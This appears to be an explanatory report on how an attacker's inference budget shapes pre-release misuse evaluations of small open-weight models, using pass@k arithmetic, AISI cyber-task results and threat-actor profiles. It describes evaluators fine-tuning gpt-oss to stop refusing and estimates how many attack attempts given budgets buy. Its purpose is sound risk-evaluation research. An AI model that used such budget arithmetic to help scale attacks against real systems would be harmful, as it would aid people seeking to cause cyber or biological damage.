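# Accounting for an attacker's inference budget when judging risk from small open-weight models

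## What an inference budget is and how it enters a risk assessment

An inference budget is the computing a user uses to run a trained AI model on a task, not including the computing used to train it. It can be counted in tokens, attempts, hours or money. A model that fails a task on a small budget may complete it on a larger one, so the budget matters when judging, before a model's release, what a malicious user could do with it. This judgement is hardest for small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately for as long as they like.

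*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives a harmless example. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), attempted ordinary command-line tasks 32 times each, starting fresh every time. On the mlflow-register task, it succeeded once. An assessor who ran that task once would almost certainly have recorded a failure, but a user who ran it 32 times would have had one working result, provided the user could tell which one worked. On another task, token-auth-websocket, all 32 attempts failed. Across all 89 tasks in the benchmark, the model solved 21.6% on the first attempt and 56.2% when a success on any of the 32 attempts counted.

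### Tokens, weights and sizes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and processing each token takes some computing. Most recent misuse tests concern agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues the next one, and this loop uses up tokens quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let frontier models, the most capable available at the time, use up to 50 million tokens in a single attempt at a cyber task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of such a run at about $10.

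An open-weight model has parameters (also called weights) that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. "Small" has no agreed meaning, but here it covers models that run on a single consumer or workstation graphics card, up to roughly 40 billion parameters. Suvarna and colleagues use a narrower test, whether a consumer device can run the model fast enough for one user, and suggest that in 2026 models below 10 billion parameters could pass it.

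### Ways to spend a budget

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines inference-time scaling as letting a model use more computation on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The user of an agent has further choices.

The user can spend the budget serially, on one long attempt, which gives the agent room to notice a mistake, go back and take another route. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so very long attempts need a workaround. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had each model replace the earlier part of its working record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

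The user can also spend the budget on many separate attempts, which is called parallel spending. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same task differ, and one may succeed where the other fails.

Either kind of spending achieves more with a verifier, meaning any check that shows whether an output works, such as a program test, an expert's opinion or a physical experiment. A user with a verifier can discard failures and stop at the first success, or give the result of the check to the model and let it continue. McFadyen and colleagues let frontier models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The models gained 25.2 percentage points over their first submission when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, found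 that they amplify a model's abilities where someone can identify the correct answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) showed that the gain is limited when the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

The same total budget can produce different results depending on how the user divides it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the ten short runs did better at the largest total tested, 10 million tokens (72.0% against 65.7%), but the single long run did better below roughly 5 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a single answer takes few tokens, the ten runs began to do better at about 219,000 tokens. Splitting the budget helps only once each run has enough tokens to make useful progress. A total alone therefore doesn't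 fully describe an attacker's budget. The comparison somewhat favours parallel runs, because it assumes the user can recognise the one good run in ten.

Evaluators can vary the budget and plot a model's success rate against it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls the result a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

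### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators write as pass@k, is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then N attempts cost cN and produce about pN successes. Evaluators call the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed the cost per success, and it approaches c/p as N grows.

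If a model completes a task 1% of the time and each attempt costs $0.10, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a success costs $10 on average. The table also includes a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and each row gives the total cost of its attempts.

| Attempts | Total cost at $0.10 each | Chance of success, p = 1% | Chance of success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
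| 1 | $0.10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | $1 | 10% | 1% |
| 32 | $3.20 | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | $10 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | $30 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | $100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A short test gives little information about success rates this low. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all of 32 attempts 72% of the time, so the 0 out of 32 on token-auth-websocket could mean that the model will never solve the task, or that a patient user could expect to solve it for a few dollars at these prices. By the usual 95% standard, 32 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 9%.

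The formula applies to a single task and doesn't work with a benchmark's average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is more realistic for a puzzle that resets after every attempt than for a live target, whose owner may notice the first failed attempt and change something.

Both c and p depend on how long each attempt may run, so neither is a fixed property of the model. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, expect a success to be very expensive when the limit on each attempt is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. They expect raising the limit to reduce the cost per success until the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong, after which the cost rises again. An attacker who wants to economise would set the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

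### A misuse evaluation, step by step

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it would give dangerous help to someone who means harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its two open-weight gpt-oss models, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The team tested the larger, more capable model, so the results do not directly measure the 20-billion-parameter model, which is the one this report counts as small.

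A risk assessment starts from a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state programme. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled adversary who could collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They meant that sum mainly to cover further training of the model, which is a separate matter from how often the adversary would then run it.

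Evaluators can't test a real attack, so they use stand-in tasks. For cyber misuse, OpenAI used capture-the-flag tasks and five cyber ranges. Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained security puzzles whose solution is a secret string that a program can check. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent must chain many steps. For biology, OpenAI used written questions about laboratory work.

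The third step is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of the model. OpenAI's team trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, trained it further on 264 security puzzles, and gave it a command line and a web browser. How much elicitation to do is also a question of budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one policy under which the resources for elicitation should reflect those of the attackers in the scenario. The reviewers scored the policy 75% on that criterion and remarked that those resources could be described in more detail.

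The evaluators then score the model, which is where the caps have their most direct effect. They limit the number of attempts, which OpenAI caps at 12 for each capture-the-flag task. Other tests allow more or fewer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists 30 attempts for Anthropic's capture-the-flag tasks, five for one of its virology tests, and often a single attempt for OpenAI's tests of whether a model can help improve AI systems. Evaluators usually also cap the turns, tokens, time or money within each attempt. AISI points out that such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but rest on the assumption that a larger budget would hardly change the result.

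The evaluators compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI's threshold is called High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on almost every test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On the cyber ranges, gpt-oss completed nothing without hints. The token cap chosen at the scoring stage can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

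The last step is the release decision, which also depends on safeguards and marginal risk, the risk that the release adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and released both models.

Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of their 12 attempts and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on the professional-level puzzles. They thought this was feasible for a well-resourced attacker working out of sight, such as one searching published source code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The first case deserves more weight than they gave it. Even at $100 an attempt, about what Irregular paid for its most expensive runs with frontier models, 367 attempts would cost $36,700, and the adversary in the scenario has at least $1 million. The estimate is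 an extrapolation and could be well off, but the 12-attempt score still reflects a much smaller budget than that adversary would have.

### Why open weights sharpen the question

Users of a closed model must go through its developer, which can limit how many requests an account makes, watch for someone retrying a forbidden task hundreds of times, suspend the account, and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. Users can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The model's refusals offer little protection, since Wallace and colleagues reduced them to nearly zero with further training. They said they weighed marginal risk more heavily than in OpenAI's earlier releases because no meaningful intervention is possible after release.

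The budget can also grow for years after the release decision. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford capabilities that were once too expensive. If the price of an attempt falls by 90%, so does the cost of a success, even though the model hasn't changed. An assessor who approves an open release is therefore also guessing how large budgets will be several years later.

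Existing rules mostly don't account for an attacker's inference budget. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that many policy proposals monitor or restrict access to computing, and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. The act's threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, which doesn't include the computing users later need to run the model.

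Much of the evidence on inference budgets comes from models too large for one graphics card. McFadyen and colleagues, AISI and Irregular tested only frontier models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has published cyber results for open-weight models, but its tests of this kind cover Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and Suvarna and colleagues use GLM-5.2 as their frontier model for comparison. Suvarna and colleagues also report results for small models, but mostly on ordinary computer tasks. Applying findings from large models to small ones needs justification, and it is not obvious whether doing so would overstate or understate the effect of a larger budget. Small models fail more often, so there are more tasks on which they could succeed after repeated attempts, but they may also make worse use of a long run.

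### Three views of the right budget

AISI's researchers would raise the test budget until more computing stops improving results, and Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, similarly argues for judging models by curves of performance against computing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) would instead have evaluators describe a particular attacker's skills and money, then set the test budget to match before seeing any results. Others expect small open-weight models to add little risk whatever the budget, either because attackers have better tools or because high running costs make free weights less valuable. Ord (2025) makes the argument about running costs for open-weight models in general in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, with an exception for misuse that needs high performance on only a few tasks.

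## The case for testing until more compute stops helping

If more compute is still raising a model's score, that score is only a lower bound on its capability. After an open release, nobody can withdraw the model if later tests show it is more capable than first estimated. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model this way as "persistent and irreversible". Extra testing can waste some compute, but it reduces the risk of releasing a capability nobody knew about.

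The argument is stronger because some attackers can spend far more than evaluators usually do. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) contrasts safety evaluations, which typically spend under $100, with a state that could easily spend $10 million. Brown also treats expensive tests as a forecast, since a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Costs should fall more slowly for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because a ten-thousandfold drop in a year would probably have to come largely from better models, which don't change those weights. The forecast still applies because cheaper hardware and more efficient software make the downloaded models cheaper to run.

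### The experiment of March 2026

For a long time low caps did little harm. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so a bigger budget mostly increased spending without improving results. AISI and Irregular found that this had begun to change with models released around November 2025. Each organisation ran frontier models from before and during that month on a subset of its private cyber tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's history as it grew.

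The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical test settings allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. In AISI's illustration, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, so b is about 5.4. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

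Returns per token diminish steeply, but AISI's runs cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. If cost grew in proportion to the token limit, two further doublings would raise the average to about $40 per attempt, which would stop very few attackers. The straight-line trend must eventually flatten, because no success rate can pass 100%, but the experiment did not find the point where it does.

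AISI and Irregular stated three limits. First, they tested only cyber tasks, and they noted that results from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, suggested that the growth might not continue for all software engineering. Second, they could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run. Third, they had enough runs to show that success rises with budget but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so more data could shift the curves and their flat stretches.

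### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tried the same idea outside cyber. They ran six frontier models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task while being told whether its answers were right, and five without that feedback. They then added AISI's earlier results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

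For the five non-cyber benchmarks, the table gives the average gain from raising the budget past the level that published evaluations normally use. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the largest of them. The last column gives the gain from splitting the largest budget into ten shorter runs.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten shorter runs |
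|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

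The gains differ greatly and depend on the token budget from which they are measured. AISI's summary of the study reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This looks inconsistent with the table because 1 million tokens is near the bottom of the range that evaluators already use for those benchmarks. Evaluators near the top of that range already get most of the gain. The two largest gains also vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

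All ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other cyber test, The Last Ones, requires an agent to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Three of the five models tested on it were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that the researchers graded against doctors' criteria, is the clearest exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the researchers allowed more than 600 times as many. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This matters for biological misuse because an attacker can't check an answer simply by running it on a computer, though results on medical advice are only weak evidence about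 laboratory work.

Despite the flat curve, a single short attempt can still understate what a model can do. Ten separate runs raised the HealthBench pass rate from 50% to 78%, and letting a model resubmit within one run added 14.2 points. Both figures count the model's best answer, however. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs without feedback by their first or last answer instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A capped score is therefore most securely a lower bound for a user who can tell good answers from bad. A score based on the best of several answers may be too high for a user who can't.

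### Why long tasks need large budgets

AISI's second argument against low caps is that they don't affect all tasks equally. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its tokens with the time a skilled human would need. The relation is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

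A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI's round numbers are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These are best read as very rough, and they rise faster than the fitted exponent suggests. At β = 1, a 40-hour task needs only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Still, longer software and cyber tasks clearly need more tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure on one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

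A larger token budget also lengthens a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks, at 80% success, rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the upward trend in horizons is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on the budget used in testing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar jump in separate work by Lyptus Research, where the 50% success horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

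The budget's large effect is well supported, but the exact 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested. According to the same post, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

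### Curves, matched budgets and a minimum informative budget

The researchers make three proposals based on these results. The simplest is to publish the whole capability curve instead of a single score, along with the test's rules, such as how many answers the model could submit and whether it learned which were right. This would be a large change from current practice. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published accounts of results on these benchmarks, including developers' own reports, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

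They also want evaluators to compare models at matched budgets, over a wide range that all the models share. Newer models gain more from long runs, so a low cap makes them look closer to their predecessors than they are. AISI follows a version of this rule when it tracks trends, keeping the 2.5-million-token cap so that results from different years remain comparable. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

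Whether an evaluator matches budgets in tokens or in money can decide how an open-weight model compares with a closed one. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two closed Anthropic models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large open-weight one. Matching tokens gives each model one run, while matching money gives DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 runs for each Opus run. A note on measuring ability by METR (2026) plots score against expenditure, which it generally measures in money, with tokens and time as alternatives. Money is the better unit for misuse because an attacker has a sum to spend and no reason to care how many tokens it buys.

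AISI's third proposal is a "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a test result reflects what the model can do rather than the limit on its budget. AISI is still working out the definition, and its approach is to check whether a model's reach has stopped growing with more compute. Reach means the set of tasks a model can solve at all, regardless of how reliably or efficiently it solves them.

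McFadyen and colleagues offer a possible way to detect a plateau, though they use it only to describe their curves. They take the score at the cap, subtract the score at half the cap, and divide by log₁₀(2), which gives the rate of improvement per tenfold increase in budget:

g = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

They call growth weak when g is below one percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On 71 cyber tasks with five runs each, one successful run adds 0.28 points, so growth would count as weak with one new success in that doubling but not with two. A stopping rule for release decisions based on this threshold would need many more runs.

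Their measure of reach has a different weakness when the concern is misuse. They count a task as within reach only if at least two of five runs solve it, which excludes lucky one-off successes. That is sensible for tracking progress, but an attacker who can repeat attempts and recognise a success needs only one. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would pass the two-in-five test only about 8% of the time, but would probably succeed for anyone who tried 20 or 30 times. A minimum informative budget for open-weight models would have to cover the number of attempts as well as the length of each one.

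Testing this way costs more. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five long runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,600 per model. Detecting a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs per task, or 21,300 runs and around $213,000 in all. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs already strain the people who test frontier models, and that some of them now get far less time to do it. Small open-weight models should cost much less to test. Even at the price of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large model, the same 21,300 runs would cost roughly $13,000.

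Evaluators can also do fewer repeated runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a test once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The program requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find. The savings will probably be smaller for dangerous tasks near the edge of a model's ability, where this requirement applies most often.

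### Whether weaker models gain as much

One objection is that all of this evidence comes from frontier models, and the weaker ones among them gained less. In the March experiment, the older models' curves flattened sooner. Across the ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between release date and the steepness of the curve was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained faster than every older one. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on The Last Ones, stopped making progress early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further.

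Large open-weight models show something similar on that range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that larger models get more out of each token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easier ones. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to make up the difference. If a small model behaves like the older frontier models, raising its cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens may reveal very little.

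The objection is a good reason not to apply the 8% or the 14 hours to a small model, but a weaker reason to test small models on small budgets. The older models gained less from long runs, but when McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on five benchmarks, splitting the budget generally helped older models more on all five. A small model could therefore stop improving early within each run and still solve many more tasks over a hundred runs.

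Release date is also a poor substitute for size. A small model from late 2026 may have learned in training to manage long tasks in ways that a much larger model from early 2025 did not. AISI's open-weight results are some evidence that a recent open model can use a larger budget about as well as a closed one of similar ability. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. But GLM-5.2 is a very large model. Finding out whether the pattern holds for a model that fits on a single graphics card requires tests on models of that size, and a few such tests exist.

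If the objection is right, the proposal also requires little compute, because an evaluator who raises the budget until the curve flattens will stop early on a model that flattens early. The only evaluator who loses much is one who fixes a low cap in advance and is wrong about the model, and so underestimates what an attacker could do with a larger budget.

### What a ceiling leaves out

A second objection is that even accurate measurements can mislead assessors who look only at a model's ceiling and ignore the cost of reaching it. Two small models might both level off at 60% on a set of dangerous tasks, one after $5 of computing per task and the other after $50,000. Almost anyone with a graphics card could get that performance from the first, while the second matters only for attackers with a lot of money, who may have better models available anyway. An assessor who looked only at the ceiling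 would treat the two releases alike and might block the second for no good reason. That would be harmful too, since open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model, and do safety research that requires access to the weights.

McFadyen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that both ends of the curve matter, the high-budget end for what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low-budget end for how accessible the capability is to everyone else. So the objection defeats a rule based only on the ceiling, but not the case for measuring the whole curve.

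A curve that plots success against tokens or dollars still doesn't show whether the user has the skill to set up the agent, or whether the target will actively defend itself. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a patient attacker's success rate on a real network could be well below the curve. To judge the level of risk, the assessor has to choose a point on the curve, and the test results alone can't determine which one. Testing across a wide range of budgets leaves room for error in that choice. If the assessor has underestimated the attacker's money, or if prices fall after the release, they can read the success rate further along the existing curve. An assessor who tested only up to the expected budget would have to run the tests again, with the weights already public.

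## The case for matching the budget to a named attacker

The relevant point on a capability curve depends on the attacker. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 2% of the time with $50 of computing and 60% of the time with $50,000. A teenager could expect roughly the 2% rate, while a criminal group or an intelligence service could reach 60%. If evaluators test only at the highest budget, they judge all three attackers by the 60% rate.

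Developers' danger thresholds also depend on the attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, and a success that took a team of engineers and $50,000 is weak evidence of what a novice could do. Five cheap attempts are equally weak evidence of what a state could do. Supporters of matched budgets therefore want evaluators to describe the attacker first and then design the test to fit.

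### Six attributes, fixed before testing

James Zhang develops this proposal in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026. Zhang synthesized published research and did not test any models.

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication, or what the attacker can do with an AI model, from writing prompts to changing its weights
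- prior domain knowledge, such as training in microbiology or hacking
- organizational capacity, from a lone individual to an institution with over a hundred members
- operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and access the attacker already has
- financial capacity, meaning what the attacker can buy
- time horizon, including time for preparation

Each attribute has four or five tiers, which allows 12,500 profiles. Zhang keeps the attributes separate because an attacker can be strong in some and weak in others. A small extremist cell may have little money but plenty of knowledge and patience, and the label "moderately capable" would group it with a gang that has the opposite strengths.

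The evaluator would choose the profile before running any tests. This follows the pre-analysis plan used in medicine and economics, in which researchers write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Zhang asks, for example, whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money a given attacker has. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, pass@5 is about 5% and pass@100 about 63%. A developer who chose between them after seeing both could make the same model look nearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

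A shared way of describing attackers would also make results comparable. Two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers. Zhang points to ratings of companies' environmental and social performance, where six agencies' scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies rated different things. This problem especially affects estimates of marginal risk, because the measurements with and without the model have to assume the same attacker.

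### How developers describe attackers now

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies, as of 21 April 2026, covering misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most are vague. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without specifying the resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia are among the developers that describe no attacker. The specific descriptions are usually about education. Amazon mentions an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic mentions an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Only one description includes a sum of money, and none includes a number of tokens or attempts.

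That one comes from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Version 1.0 of its policy, from July 2024, describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. The danger threshold is a substantial chance that this person could break critical infrastructure. An evaluator can convert this budget into a number of attempts. At $3 per million tokens, the price Zhang cites for output from Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, $1 million buys about 333 billion tokens, or some 6,700 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

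Other developers state a principle but give no numbers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that the resources for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes this sentence from the 2025 version, which is also the version in Zhang's survey, and the February 2026 revision leaves it almost unchanged. The framework still describes attackers as "low-skilled", "medium-skilled", "expert" or "well-resourced". It gives examples of education for some of these categories but no budget for any. "Extrapolated" is also ambiguous. It could mean that testers should spend what the attacker would spend, or that they may spend less and estimate the rest.

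OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says evaluations should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which includes further training if the company plans to release the weights. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI considers cost when deciding which risks to track, by asking whether the same actor could already have caused the harm for the same cost using older tools. But the thresholds themselves don't include cost. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, don't include it either. They refer to "small organizations", novices and experts.

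OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the company's Astra model under the framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

Meta comes closer to listing what an evaluator needs. In version 2.0 of its policy, from April 2026, Meta commits to modeling "competent, incentivized adversaries" and considering their money, computing, restricted materials and laboratory access. But Zhang found that the policy still describes attackers as "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" or "a group with extensive resources", so the evaluator knows which resources to consider but not how much of each to assume.

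A developer with a vague policy can still run a specific test. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure budget that appears nowhere in the company's general policy. Still, outsiders can't hold a developer to an attacker it never described. Zhang also notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model after release.

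### From a profile to a test

Zhang works through two example profiles but gives only general advice, such as testing over several continuous sessions. Turning a profile into numbers takes a few more assumptions.

One example is a criminal group of five people who want quick money. They can build software around a model, know little about their target, rent their machines and expect to finish within a week. Their financial tier runs from $50,000 to $1 million. If they spend $50,000 on computing at $3 per million tokens, they can buy about 16.7 billion tokens. With 50 million tokens allowed per attempt, as in AISI's tests, they can afford 333 attempts at $150 each.

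Time sets a second limit. If an attempt takes ten hours, one machine can finish 16 in a week, and 20 machines can finish 320. The test should allow the smaller of the two numbers:

attempts = min(money ÷ cost per attempt, machines × attempts each machine can finish)

The full profile then leads to a test like this one:

| Attribute | The criminal group | What the test allows |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Builds software around a model | A version of the model without refusals, custom agent software and connected tools |
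| Prior domain knowledge | Knows basic concepts and follows instructions | Help with basic steps, none with expert ones |
| Organizational capacity | Five people with an informal leader | Parallel sessions whose results testers can combine |
| Operational infrastructure | Rented machines and commercial tools | 20 rented machines and tools anyone can buy |
| Financial capacity | $50,000 to $1 million | $50,000 of computing, enough for 333 attempts |
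| Time horizon | One day to one week | One week, enough for 320 attempts |

If the model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, 320 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. Twelve attempts, the number OpenAI allows on its capture-the-flag tasks, give an 11% chance. An evaluator who made 12 attempts would therefore probably miss a task that this group would probably achieve with 320, assuming the group could recognise a success.

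Matching the group attempt for attempt is expensive, because an attacker can concentrate on one task while the evaluator has to cover many. Making 320 attempts on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3.4 million at $150 per attempt.

The result also depends heavily on the price. The $3 figure is for text the model writes, but agents mostly reread earlier text, which usually costs less. At AISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an attempt of 50 million tokens would cost about $0.60, so $50,000 would pay for more than 80,000 attempts. The group's 20 machines could still finish only 320 in a week, so time and hardware would limit the attacker long before money did.

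This matters even more in Zhang's other example, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and has been planning for several months. At $150 an attempt, the researcher could afford six, so pass@5 would be about right. But if the model fits on a graphics card the researcher already owns, each attempt costs little more than electricity. Four months of continuous running would allow 288 ten-hour attempts, almost as many as the criminal group gets for $50,000. Even if each attempt took five times as long on that card, the researcher would have time for 57.

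An assessor who set the test budget by the attacker's wealth alone would therefore test a small open-weight model too little. Hundreds of attempts may still not help the researcher much, since someone would have to work out which answers were correct.

### One release reaches every attacker

Matching a test to one attacker works best when the developer can control who uses the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. They divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and observe that an open release reaches all four. They would therefore assess the most a well-resourced actor could get out of the model, and would treat an open model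 as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

This is a good argument against using a single profile, but an evaluator can use several. If the testers record the tokens and outcome of every attempt, they can get results for both a lone amateur and a criminal group from the same runs. The attacker with the largest budget then determines how much testing is needed, which makes the proposal similar to AISI's.

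People still disagree about which attackers belong on the list. A state with $10 million to spend could test any small model far beyond what the criminal group can afford, but it probably has better options than a small model. Tse and colleagues partly accept this reasoning, since they ask for only light checks on releases well below the frontier.

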